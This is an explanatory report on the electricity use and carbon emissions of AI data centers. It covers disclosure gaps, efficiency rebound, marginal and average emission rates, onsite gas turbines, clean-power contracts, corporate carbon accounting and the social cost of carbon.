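The study covers all the computing at these sites, including video and ordinary business software, so it can't show how much of the pollution comes from AI. It also misses some sites. A comparison with IEA figures in the preprint suggests that the 403 data centers used between 56 and 82% of the electricity that all American hyperscale data centers use. An earlier study estimated emissions of 10.5 million tonnes for 2018. Since then, by these estimates, electricity use has risen about 3.6 times and emissions about 2.4 times, which suggests that cleaner grids have offset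 part of the growth.

### What companies don't disclose

Outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that the Harvard group's modeling was reasonable because companies aren't open about their power use and pollution. Such models can still be badly wrong. The group's emissions estimate fell by more than 40% between the preprint and the published paper. If companies had published each site's electricity use and power supply, most of the modeling would have been unnecessary.

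The few figures that companies have disclosed are hard to compare. Google published a figure for its median prompt and explained its method. Sam Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the method. The French company Mistral published life-cycle emissions for a short chat. Anthropic has published no figures per prompt or per token, according to Hausfather, even though its coding agent is among the heaviest uses measured. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.2% of model pages on Hugging Face have the emissions field filled in. Chip makers don't disclose their manufacturing emissions, so estimates of embodied emissions remain rough.

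The most useful missing figure is the number of requests of each kind that the companies handle. At Hausfather's rate, heavy agentic use takes about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year, so 140 million people like him would use as much electricity as all AI-focused data centers did in 2025. The true number of such users is surely far smaller, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is one million or twenty million. Without such figures, no one can tell whether discouraging any particular use would make much difference.

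### Why better efficiency hasn't lowered the total

AI has become much more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median prompt in one year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025. If all their work became ten times more efficient that year, they would have done 15 times as much of it. The main AI companies reported about three times as many active users, so most of the increase would have come from more work for each user, harder tasks and more training.

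Part of this is a rebound effect. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency leads to so much extra use that total consumption rises. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Hausfather thinks this is happening with AI. He calculates that his eight weeks of agentic use would have taken 950 kilowatt-hours on 2020 hardware instead of 170. Hardly anyone would have run those agents at 2020 costs, so the difference of 780 kilowatt-hours isn't a real saving.

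Even very large efficiency gains have not been enough to hold down total electricity use. The figures don't prove that these gains caused the growth, because models also became much more useful and investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. Some of the extra use would have come anyway, and without the efficiency gains it would have needed more electricity per task.

A small shift from chat to agents can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Agent prompts like Hausfather's use about 600 times as much energy as chat prompts. If every kind of request became ten times more efficient, total electricity use would return to its old level once just 1.5% of prompts had switched from chat to agents like his. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that better models, software and hardware could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, but a similar shift could easily cancel that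 saving.

Efficiency gains have held down data centers' electricity use before. American data centers used nearly the same amount of electricity throughout the 2010s, although the work they did grew enormously, because operators improved cooling, kept servers busier and moved work from small, wasteful server rooms into hyperscale sites. Some of those gains are hard to repeat. Cooling and other overhead now take only 8% of the energy for a Gemini prompt, so even eliminating them would save little. Better models and chips could still save a great deal of energy, but total use will stay flat only if demand grows slowly enough for efficiency to keep up, as it did in the 2010s.

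The supply of chips and power currently limits AI more than demand does. When software doubles the output of each chip, a company that can sell all the computing it can provide uses the extra output to serve more customers or train a larger model, and its data center draws about as much power as before. Efficiency could start to reduce electricity use if customers had as much AI as they wanted, or if investors stopped paying for new data centers.

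## Which power plants run because of AI

A data center's average emissions, its proportional share of what the grid emits, can differ a good deal from the emissions it causes. Without it, the grid's nuclear plants, wind farms and solar panels would mostly produce as much as they do now, and other plants would burn less fuel. Guidi and colleagues used averages in their own study, but say that anyone deciding where to put a new data center should instead estimate how much it would change total emissions.

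### One data center counted three ways

Suppose the 100-megawatt site from the earlier example, which uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, joins a grid that gets 40% of its electricity from gas, 18% from coal and the rest from nuclear plants and renewables. The gas plants emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and the coal plants emit 1,000. The grid averages 340 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average, so the site's share of emissions is 298,000 tonnes a year.

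In the short run, the set of power plants on the grid is fixed, and the grid operator calls on them roughly in order of running cost. The emissions from extra demand therefore depend on which plant is next in line. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the average running cost of American coal units in 2025 at $31 per megawatt-hour and that of gas units at $47. But the cheapest gas units cost only $14, so the next plant may burn either fuel. In the United States it is more often gas, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). If gas plants meet the site's demand in 80% of hours and coal plants in the other 20%, the site causes 456,000 tonnes of emissions a year. On a windy night when the operator would otherwise have switched off some turbines, the same demand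 might cause no emissions.

A data center can run for decades, long enough for companies to build new power plants or change their plans for closing old ones. *Long-Run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity* (Gagnon, 2024) defines the long-run marginal rate as the emissions that a change in demand causes, including the effects of these changes to the grid. Suppose developers respond to the new site by building wind and solar farms that supply 60% of its electricity, and gas supplies the rest. The site then causes 140,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If the local utility instead delays closing an old coal plant, and coal and gas each supply half of the site's electricity, the site causes 613,000 tonnes a year.

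| Way of counting | What supplies the site | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A proportional share of every plant on the grid | 340 | 298,000 |
| Short-run marginal | Existing gas plants in 80% of hours, coal plants in 20% | 520 | 456,000 |
| Long-run marginal, new clean plants | 60% new wind and solar, 40% gas | 160 | 140,000 |
| Long-run marginal, delayed coal closure | 50% coal, 50% gas | 700 | 613,000 |

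In *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, Gagnon and Cole (2022) compared the three kinds of rate and found that the long-run rate best predicted how a change in demand would affect emissions. In their results it was also much lower than the short-run rate, because extra demand led developers to build clean plants. Congress cut the tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025, so the gap in the United States is probably smaller now. The long-run rate is the most relevant one for a data center, but nobody can measure it directly. Researchers have to estimate it with a model, using assumptions about future fuel prices and policies, whereas anyone can calculate the average rate from a grid's annual statistics.

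### When a cap limits the total

The European Union requires power plants and heavy industry to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and it caps the number of allowances. If a German gas plant burns more fuel to supply a data center, its owner has to buy more allowances. This pushes up their price until another company, perhaps a steelmaker, emits less. As long as the cap is fixed, the data center raises the cost of meeting it but not total emissions.

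By the same reasoning, a data center's contract with a wind farm doesn't lower total emissions under the cap, because it leaves more allowances for other companies to use. An AI company that argues its gas power doesn't raise total emissions because of the cap therefore can't also claim that its wind power reduces them.

The cap isn't completely fixed, though. The economist Grischa Perino pointed out in 2018 that the EU had just adopted rules to cancel some allowances when companies hold a large surplus. Extra demand shrinks the surplus, so the EU cancels fewer allowances and total emissions can rise. Governments may also loosen a cap if it becomes too expensive. The EU's cap doesn't yet cover home heating or road fuel. If data centers raise electricity prices and a family therefore keeps its gas boiler instead of buying a heat pump, the cap doesn't force cuts elsewhere to offset the boiler's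 emissions. The cap also doesn't apply to a chip factory in Taiwan, and the United States has no national cap.

Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos (2026), in *Powering the Future of AI*, modeled the power systems of 33 European countries under 21 scenarios for AI's growth. AI added 73 to 723 terawatt-hours to demand by 2050 and risked pushing cumulative emissions between 2030 and 2050 over the carbon budget by 67 to 181 million tonnes. Until about 2045, coal and oil plants ran more in most scenarios than they would have without AI. In some of the slower-growth scenarios, new clean power met the added demand, and emissions were up to 12 million tonnes lower than without AI. Even the largest overshoot averages only about 9 million tonnes a year across the 33 countries. If the EU kept to its emissions cap, other companies would have to cut their emissions by roughly that much more.

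### Old coal plants and new gas plants

American grid models give much larger numbers. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) describes a model of 26 grid regions, run with and without growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining. This growth could raise the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by up to 28%. Coal plants would run more to supply Northern Virginia, and gas plants would meet most of the new demand in Texas.

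An earlier version of the project, the Open Energy Outlook Initiative's *Open Energy Outlook for the United States*, estimated an extra 275 million tonnes a year by 2030. It assumed that the federal clean energy subsidies then in force would continue, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the results, Texas would use more wind power. The loss of the subsidies probably explains part of the change from wind to gas, since restoring them would reduce data center emissions, according to the later study.

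In the later study, data centers add more emissions when gas is cheap than when it is expensive. Cheap gas lowers emissions before data centers are added, because gas plants replace coal plants. But the idle coal plants start up again when data centers increase demand. When gas is expensive, renewables meet more of that demand. Cheap gas can therefore give a grid low average emissions but high marginal emissions, which are those caused by additional demand.

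*Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that favors clean energy, used a federal laboratory's planning model to project how data centers would be powered. Under current policies, gas and coal would provide more than 60% of the generation needed for data centers in 2035. This would raise power plant emissions by 229 million tonnes a year, or 342 million if demand grows faster. With the federal tax credits restored, gas and coal would still supply nearly half of the data centers' electricity through 2032, but after that wind and solar would meet nearly all of the growth in their demand.

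*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, has a smaller estimate because it only compares fast growth in data centers with growth that was already strong. It found that power emissions in 2035 would be 6 to 13% higher with fast growth, but still lower than in 2024. Until 2030, existing gas and coal plants would meet 55 to 85% of the additional demand, because developers can't get many more new plants running by then.

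In most of the American models, existing fossil fuel plants supply much of AI's additional electricity this decade. The models' results differ more for the 2030s because they use different assumptions about fuel prices, clean energy costs and government policy.

Many utilities give data centers as a reason for delaying coal closures or building gas plants, according to Clemmer and colleagues. In its 2025 analysis, the NC State and Carnegie Mellon group expected more than 25 gigawatts of aging coal plants to keep running to meet the added demand, as Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) reported. A new North Carolina law also dropped some of the carbon goals of Duke Energy, a large utility, after the company said it needed more flexibility to meet rising demand.

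AI is only one of the reasons American coal use rose in 2025. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes the rise to higher gas prices and to slower coal plant closures, which federal policy supported.

### Gas turbines at the data center

Many data center developers don't want to wait for grid power. A new transmission line can take four to eight years in a rich country, while a crew can install a gas turbine within weeks of delivery. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), developers intend to build onsite generation for roughly 30% of planned American data center capacity, and nearly three-quarters of that generation would run on natural gas.

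Most onsite gas projects at American data centers are still plans. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, counted 47 gigawatts of proposed and active projects. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of the projects, which helps explain why the agency expects just 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

Onsite gas also has practical drawbacks. An AI data center's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and the center has to keep running when a turbine breaks down. The IEA calculates that developers therefore need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and *The IEA Weighs in* puts the wait for a new one at five years. Connecting to the grid may be just as quick for a company that hasn't already secured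 its turbines.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much onsite gas would add to emissions. The researchers compiled a list of 9,946 data centers worldwide, identified those that probably serve AI, and combined those centers' documented power plans with forecasts for each grid. They estimated that onsite generation would supply 20% of the electricity for AI data centers in the United States by 2030. Most of it would come from simple-cycle gas turbines, which waste the exhaust heat that more efficient combined-cycle plants use to generate extra power.

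In Texas, AI data centers would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the state's grid got no cleaner. The expected growth of renewables and decline of coal would cut that to 10 million if every site used the grid, but the planned onsite gas would raise the total to 16 million. In Tennessee, onsite gas raises the carbon intensity of AI's electricity from the grid's 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512. These estimates depend on companies carrying out their plans and continuing to run the turbines. The added emissions would be lower if companies switched to the grid once a connection was ready and kept the turbines for emergencies.

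Climate policy is much less effective when a data center has its own turbines, because cleaning up the grid doesn't reduce their emissions. In Xie and colleagues' scenario where grids are on course for net zero emissions by 2050, the emissions added by onsite generation in the United States make up 35% of the worldwide total for AI data centers in 2030. That is more than AI data centers in all other countries combined would emit.

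### What the companies are buying

Gas also makes up a growing share of the power plants proposed for the grid. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) reports that fossil fuel projects rose from 26% of the potential generation in the American grid connection queue in August 2024 to 51% two years later. In a selection of major American data center projects, 70% of the planned supply was fossil-fueled, 15% was ordinary grid power and 15% was renewable. The report puts the fossil share at 64% for Amazon's new projects. The shift toward fossil fuels is clear, although developers abandon many projects in the queue and a selection of large projects may not represent the whole industry.

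In November 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI lab so far. Anthropic says it chose gas because it "can be brought online quickly", can follow changes in demand, and is plentiful where the company is considering building. It says it is also considering renewables and will invest in carbon removal. According to Joshi, the company describes renewables as too expensive in the documents for its stock market listing.

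Joshi estimates that the generators would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. That is what 1.7 gigawatts of generators would emit if they all ran at full power all year and produced 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If Anthropic needs as much spare capacity as the IEA suggests, they would emit 3.5 to 4.6 million tonnes, or somewhat more if they are less efficient than a typical gas plant. Even 3.5 million tonnes equals the average emissions of about a dozen 100-megawatt sites on the American grid.

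The local utility is building three gas plants to supply Hyperion, Meta's giant campus in Louisiana, again because the campus needs steady power soon. Meta says it will match its electricity use with purchases of clean power. Those purchases will make up for the gas only if they lead to wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built.

### Contracts for clean power

Technology companies are also the largest corporate buyers of renewable power. They signed about 40% of all corporate renewable power purchase agreements in 2025, Modern Power Systems reported. The buyer promises to pay for a plant's output for many years, and the developer can use that promise to borrow the money to build it. Google alone signed more than 170 agreements for over 22 gigawatts of clean electricity between 2010 and 2024, according to Clemmer and colleagues. Renewable contracts cover a smaller share of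 data centers' electricity use in Europe, where Joshi puts it at only a fifth in 2025.

The companies have also signed contracts for sources that can run day and night, including nuclear power and advanced geothermal plants, which draw heat from deep underground. Their conditional agreements with planned small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but several of the reactor designs have never been built. Batteries are closer to deployment. The IEA thinks data centers could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of storage by 2030, mainly to smooth swings in their own demand, and some of it could also help the grid.

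Hausfather argues in The Climate Brink that AI could be useful for climate policy. Replacing most fossil fuels would take about three times as much electricity as the world generates now. AI companies have the money and impatience to pay for new transmission lines and for the first expensive reactors and geothermal plants, as earlier corporate buyers did for wind and solar. If the tenth plant costs much less than the first, other customers can afford the same technology. He thinks the AI boom could make the grid cleaner than it was before, but only if the companies buy clean power instead of onsite gas.

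The argument is plausible because wind and solar became much cheaper as more people bought them, but the size of the benefit is much harder to estimate. Rhodium Group thinks the companies' support for new technologies matters, but its effects will probably come later. The additional emissions from gas and coal are happening now. A sharp fall in AI spending could also leave reactor and geothermal developers without their main customers.

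### What else could use the power

The opposite argument is that AI takes resources the rest of the economy needs to stop burning fossil fuels. A megawatt-hour of clean electricity prevents about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it replaces gas power and about 1 tonne if it replaces coal power. In a heat pump that replaces a gas boiler, it prevents about 0.6 tonnes. In electric cars, it prevents about 1.3 tonnes of emissions from gasoline, based on Hausfather's mileage figures for typical cars. The electricity for the 100-megawatt site could run about 250,000 electric cars and prevent nearly 1.2 million tonnes of emissions a year.

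But canceling the data center wouldn't put those cars on the road. People usually keep a gasoline car because an electric one costs too much or they have nowhere to charge it, and rarely because the country is short of electricity. The 1.2 million tonnes is therefore the most that AI could displace by using this electricity. The actual amount depends on whether data centers raise power prices or delay connections enough to change what other people buy.

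Amazon buys electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. If that power had gone to other customers, fossil fuel plants could have produced less. Microsoft's agreement to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, in the same state, adds clean power to the grid. Amazon's contract does so only if it keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed. A company can describe electricity from either kind of deal as carbon-free.

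Grid connections and equipment are also scarce. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, and ESG Post's *Renewables and nuclear to supply 50% of global power by 2030* lists renewables, storage and large users such as data centers among them. Transformers, which wind farms and car-charging stations also need, take two to three years to arrive. Rhodium Group expects data center demand to raise the cost of all new power plants and grid equipment, including those built for other customers. A gas turbine shortage does less damage to climate policy. It may slow the replacement of coal in some countries, but it could also push buyers toward solar power and batteries.

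The argument that AI takes resources from clean energy is weakest for capital. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production, but most of that money would not have gone into wind farms or heat pumps, because investors who want shares in a fast-growing software business seldom see a regulated electricity network as a substitute. AI borrowing could still harm clean energy by raising interest rates. Nearly all of a solar farm's costs come at the start, so it depends heavily on cheap loans.

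The grid models measure only part of this tradeoff. Clemmer and colleagues assume the same electricity demand from homes, vehicles and factories in every scenario, regardless of the number of data centers. Their figure of 229 million tonnes therefore includes emissions from coal and gas generation that clean power could have replaced if data centers had not used it. It excludes emissions from households that decide against a heat pump because their electricity bills have risen, so the estimates of crowding out could be too low.

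Hemmati and colleagues found that AI could displace clean power if demand for AI later collapses. In their scenarios where this happens after 2035, Europe ends up with about 40 gigawatts more gas capacity, and fewer renewables and batteries, than if AI had kept growing. Companies have already paid for the gas and nuclear plants by then, so it is cheaper to keep using them than to build anything new.

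Crowding out looks like the larger effect for the rest of this decade, at least in the United States. If grid connections and equipment limit how many clean plants developers can finish, a new contract from an AI company mostly changes who gets the power. Rhodium Group's finding that extra demand adds little new capacity before 2030 supports this view. In the 2030s, the supply of clean power can respond more to demand, and AI companies' money could increase it significantly if they are still willing to spend it on clean power and governments let developers build.

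### Two ways of reporting the same electricity

Companies report these emissions in two ways under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for corporate carbon accounts. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the power a company has contracted for or covered with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of clean generation. For its 2024 financial year, Microsoft reported nearly 10 million tonnes from its electricity using the location-based method and less than 0.3 million using the market-based method.

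Neither figure measures the emissions that Microsoft's electricity use caused. The location-based figure omits the benefit of a wind farm that exists only because Microsoft agreed to buy its output. The market-based figure can count electricity as emission-free because Microsoft bought a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway. The emissions Microsoft caused could exceed even the location-based figure if coal plants supply much of the extra power.

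Another problem is that solar farms don't produce electricity during all the hours when data centers use it. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day, and buys that much from a solar farm that produces for eight hours a day. On paper its supply is entirely solar, but in the other 16 hours it draws 1,600 megawatt-hours, two-thirds of its electricity, from whatever plants are running. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study from Google, notes that a company can buy enough wind and solar power to match its annual use and still depend on carbon-emitting grid power for more than half its demand. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) calls this gap the "timing wedge" and argues that it is the main way AI's demand raises emissions.

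Other customers use the surplus solar power at midday. On a grid that burns coal all day, that surplus may prevent as much carbon dioxide as the data center causes at night, but it may prevent almost none on a grid that already has more solar power at noon than it can use.

In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that companies match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power from plants that could supply their grid. Google has supported hourly matching for years. Amazon and Meta have backed a different approach, which compares the emissions a company's demand causes with the emissions its purchases prevent, wherever the plants are. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) examines a version called carbon matching. Under this rule, a California data center that causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions for each megawatt-hour it uses could offset them by paying for less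 than a megawatt-hour of solar power in a region that still burns a lot of coal.

Carbon matching could cut more emissions per dollar, because companies would pay for clean power where the grid is dirtiest. But it relies on estimates of marginal emissions that nobody can check directly, and companies would have an incentive to choose favorable ones. Hourly matching is easier to audit and rewards storage and power available at night. But it costs more, so companies might buy a smaller amount of clean power overall.

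The best evidence for hourly matching comes from studies of hydrogen made with electricity. In those reviewed by *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025), hourly matching consistently limited the additional emissions, while annual matching often failed to, partly because producers bought power from renewable plants that would have been built anyway. Hourly matching would probably be harder for AI companies, because most data centers can't pause as easily as hydrogen producers when the wind drops. But annual matching has the same weakness in both industries.

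### Climate targets that have slipped

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon promised carbon-free electricity and net zero emissions by 2030 or 2040. According to Clemmer and colleagues, by early 2026 Google's emissions had risen 51% above their 2019 level and Microsoft's more than 23% above their 2020 level. Amazon's rose 6% in 2024 after falling for two years. Google and Microsoft have kept their 2030 goals, but their talk of a moonshot and a marathon suggests they are no longer confident of meeting them.

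Buying more clean electricity would not be enough to put Microsoft back on course to meet its emissions target, because its market-based electricity emissions are already close to zero. The growth in its reported total comes mainly from the steel, concrete and chips in new data centers. If Microsoft used the location-based figure for its electricity, its total would be nearly 10 million tonnes higher.

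## What AI's emissions cost people who live later

A tonne of carbon dioxide that a power plant emits to run a data center in 2026 will do much of its harm after 2050. The social cost of carbon estimates that harm in money, so people can compare it with the price of electricity or the profits from AI. The estimate depends on how much damage warming does and how much weight people today give to losses in the distant future.

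### How economists price a tonne

The most detailed official estimate is in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The agency starts with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300. It uses a climate model to calculate how much warmer extra emissions now would make each year. Damage models then convert the warming into deaths, lost crops, higher energy bills, less productive workers and flooded coasts, and put a money value on each. The agency discounts each year's damage to its value in the year of the emissions and adds up the results. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, climate and damage, and takes the average.

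Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and each degree of warming reduces it by 2%, or $2 trillion. At the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, one tonne adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree, which costs the world about 90 cents a year. The warming lasts, so the loss recurs every year for centuries. If economists discount future losses by 2% a year, the total is worth $45 today. At 5%, it is worth $18. Published estimates are usually higher, partly because the yearly loss grows as the world gets hotter and richer.

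Deaths account for the largest share of damages in both models for which EPA gives a breakdown. For a tonne emitted in 2030, they make up $104 of the $219 total in one model and $179 of $233 in the other. Farming losses add $103 in the first model but only $4 in the second. The similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are made up of different damages.

### Why the discount rate matters so much

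The discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. At 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $138 today. At 5%, it counts as less than $8. Even at 2%, the same damage in 200 years counts as only $19, although much of the warming from carbon dioxide emitted today will remain then.

Economists usually choose the rate with a formula that goes back to the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey's "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928):

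*r = ρ + ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, *ρ*, is how much less a given amount of well-being counts for each year it lies in the future. The elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

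The *ηg* term accounts for later people probably being richer. The *ρ* term gives their well-being less weight simply because they live later, which Ramsey called "ethically indefensible".

Stern largely agreed with Ramsey. His 2006 review set *η* at 1 and *ρ* at 0.1%, which was above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The American economist William Nordhaus objected in a 2007 review of Stern's work, and his own model set *ρ* at 1.5% and *η* at 2. Applying the same growth rate of 1.5% a year to both pairs of values shows how much these choices matter.

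| | *ρ* | *η* | Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.6% | $204 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 4.5% | $12 |
| EPA, central case | 0.2% | 1.24 | 2.1% | $130 |

Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match what investments actually earn. If $12 invested at 4.5% grows to $1,000 in a century, spending $50 now to prevent $1,000 of damage looks like a poor way to help later people, who would be better off with the $50 in a fund. That argument is good if someone will set up the fund, but otherwise later people get the damage and no money. Stern counted later people's well-being almost fully and assumed that an extra dollar loses value slowly as people get richer. Those assumptions arguably imply that the present generation should save far more of its income than anyone does, even apart from climate change.

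The gap between the two approaches has since narrowed. EPA mostly follows Nordhaus's method of looking at market rates, but it uses the return on safe US government bonds and accounts for risk separately. Those bonds earned an average of 1.5 to 2% after inflation from 1991 to 2020, depending on the measure of inflation. Surveys of economists who have published on discounting or climate change also found a median of 2%. A rate of 5% is now hard to defend for safe, long-term comparisons, even for someone who rejects Stern's ethics.

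### What a tonne costs

EPA estimates that a tonne emitted in 2020 does $120 of damage at a starting discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%, all in 2020 dollars. The US government had previously used $51. A tonne emitted in 2035 does more damage because the world will be hotter and have more to lose, so the three figures rise to $158, $248 and $408.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the cost several times higher, at more than $1,200 a tonne, with a 95% range of $399 to $2,015. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its own warmer and cooler years. Bilal and Känzig instead examined what happened to output after the whole planet had been unusually warm, using data from 173 countries between 1960 and 2019. They found that a lasting rise of 1°C cuts world output by more than 20%, compared with 1 to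 3% in earlier work.

Their explanation is that global temperature, especially ocean temperature, predicts droughts, high winds and extreme rain much better than a country's own temperature does. When they reran their model with local temperatures, the cost fell to $149 a tonne. The higher figure therefore comes from their estimate of the damage, not from an unusually low discount rate. In the round-number example, using the higher figure would raise the loss from 90 cents a year to $9.

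Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that anyone can estimate such effects reliably from past data, because the effect of temperature varies between places and changes as countries grow richer, and because a few economic disasters or booms can sway the results. Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a hostile commentary on this research, reports that Curtin and Burgess found Bilal and Känzig's result to depend on the period studied and on the treatment of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. Bilal and Känzig, however, report similar results for several periods and with El Niño left out.

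A harder objection to answer is that a few warm years may not have the same effect as slow, permanent warming, which gives people time to adapt. The estimate also implies that world output would already be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960, a very large loss for economists to have missed. Bilal and Känzig reply that the loss built up in small steps and that the economy's ordinary ups and downs hid it.

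Owen and Schneider (2026) offer a milder criticism in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. They treat the result as part of a wider range of uncertainty, but prefer local data because a single global relationship can't show which regions and industries lose. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* is less persuasive. It objects that an early version fell outside the range of previous estimates, but any important correction would do the same.

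The $1,200 figure is less useful as a central estimate than as a warning that damage could be much higher. Criticism of the figure applies less directly to EPA's two detailed models, which add up separate estimates for deaths, crops and other losses. Curtin and Burgess also do not deny that carbon emissions do harm.

### The US government has stopped using the figure

In 2008, an American appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because officials had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero". For most of the time since, federal agencies have included a social cost of carbon when weighing the costs and benefits of new rules.

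President Trump ended this practice in January 2025 with an order that disbanded the group responsible for the government's estimates. A White House memo that May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), told agencies they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where the law requires agencies to consider emissions, the memo told them to do the minimum and normally count only effects within the United States.

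The agency that produced the 2023 estimates soon followed the new policy. When it proposed repealing limits on power plant emissions, it put no price on the added climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). It has since completed the repeal, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. In February 2026, Trump also revoked the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*).

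Clark leaves out the money value of the damage, citing uncertainty about growth, population, technology and discount rates. These uncertainties are real, but leaving the damage out in practice means counting it as zero, which is outside the range of every estimate discussed here. A range of values would convey the uncertainty better.

### The bill for AI

The IEA's projection of 350 million tonnes from data centers in 2035 makes it possible to estimate the damage from a single year's emissions.

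| Value used | Dollars per tonne | Damage from 350 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, damage within the United States only (value for 2030) | 14 to 16 | about $5 billion |
| EPA, 2.5% starting rate | 158 | $55 billion |
| EPA, 2% starting rate | 248 | $87 billion |
| EPA, 1.5% starting rate | 408 | $143 billion |
| Bilal and Känzig | 1,200 | $420 billion |

The familiar figure of $190 a tonne would put the damage at about $66 billion, but the $190 figure is for emissions in 2020, so it is too low for emissions in 2035.

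The table covers all data centers. The AI-focused ones emitted roughly 67 million tonnes in 2025, by the earlier estimate. At EPA's central value of $212 a tonne for that year, the damage comes to about $14 billion. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the IEA, so the damage equals about 3.5% of that spending.

The damage looks much larger when compared with the price of electricity. At the central value for 2026, an average megawatt-hour of American electricity causes about $73 of climate damage, while the average gas unit costs $47 per megawatt-hour to run. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would cause about $64 million of damage a year. For individual users, the amounts are mostly tiny. A thousand ordinary chatbot prompts would cause about 6 cents of damage, and Hausfather's heavy use of agents would cause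 about $80 a year.

These sums exclude emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, and any extra emissions that result if AI makes oil cheaper or speeds up economic growth. They also exclude methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines before the fuel reaches a turbine. EPA estimates that a tonne of methane emitted in 2035 causes $2,842 in damage, more than 11 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

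The price per tonne is incomplete as well. EPA's models omit most damage from storms and changing rainfall, and leave out wildfires, ocean acidification, war and migration. They also omit much of the risk that warming will set off an abrupt change, such as the death of the Amazon forest. The agency therefore thinks its figures are probably too low. However, the calculation also excludes AI's benefits, including any emissions it prevents.

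### Who bears the damage

Most of the climate damage from American data centers will occur outside the United States. EPA estimates that a tonne emitted in 2030 will cause $219 or $233 of damage, depending on the model, with only $16 or $14 of it inside the country. These domestic figures omit much of what Americans would lose through trade, foreign investments and instability abroad. Another EPA model, which covers more kinds of damage, produces a domestic estimate of $37, but most of the harm would still fall on people in other countries.

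Katharine Ricke and three colleagues estimated the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide country by country in *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018). In their main scenario, a tonne costs India $86 and the United States $48, and India bears about a fifth of the world total. Canada, Russia and northern Europe gain, because the study assumes that cold economies benefit from some warming. The results depend heavily on assumptions, and EPA points out that the American figure ranges from $9 to $332.

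Bilal and Känzig find that the harm from warming is spread more evenly around the world. Hot and poor countries seem to suffer more in their data too, but the comparison is too noisy for them to estimate how much more.

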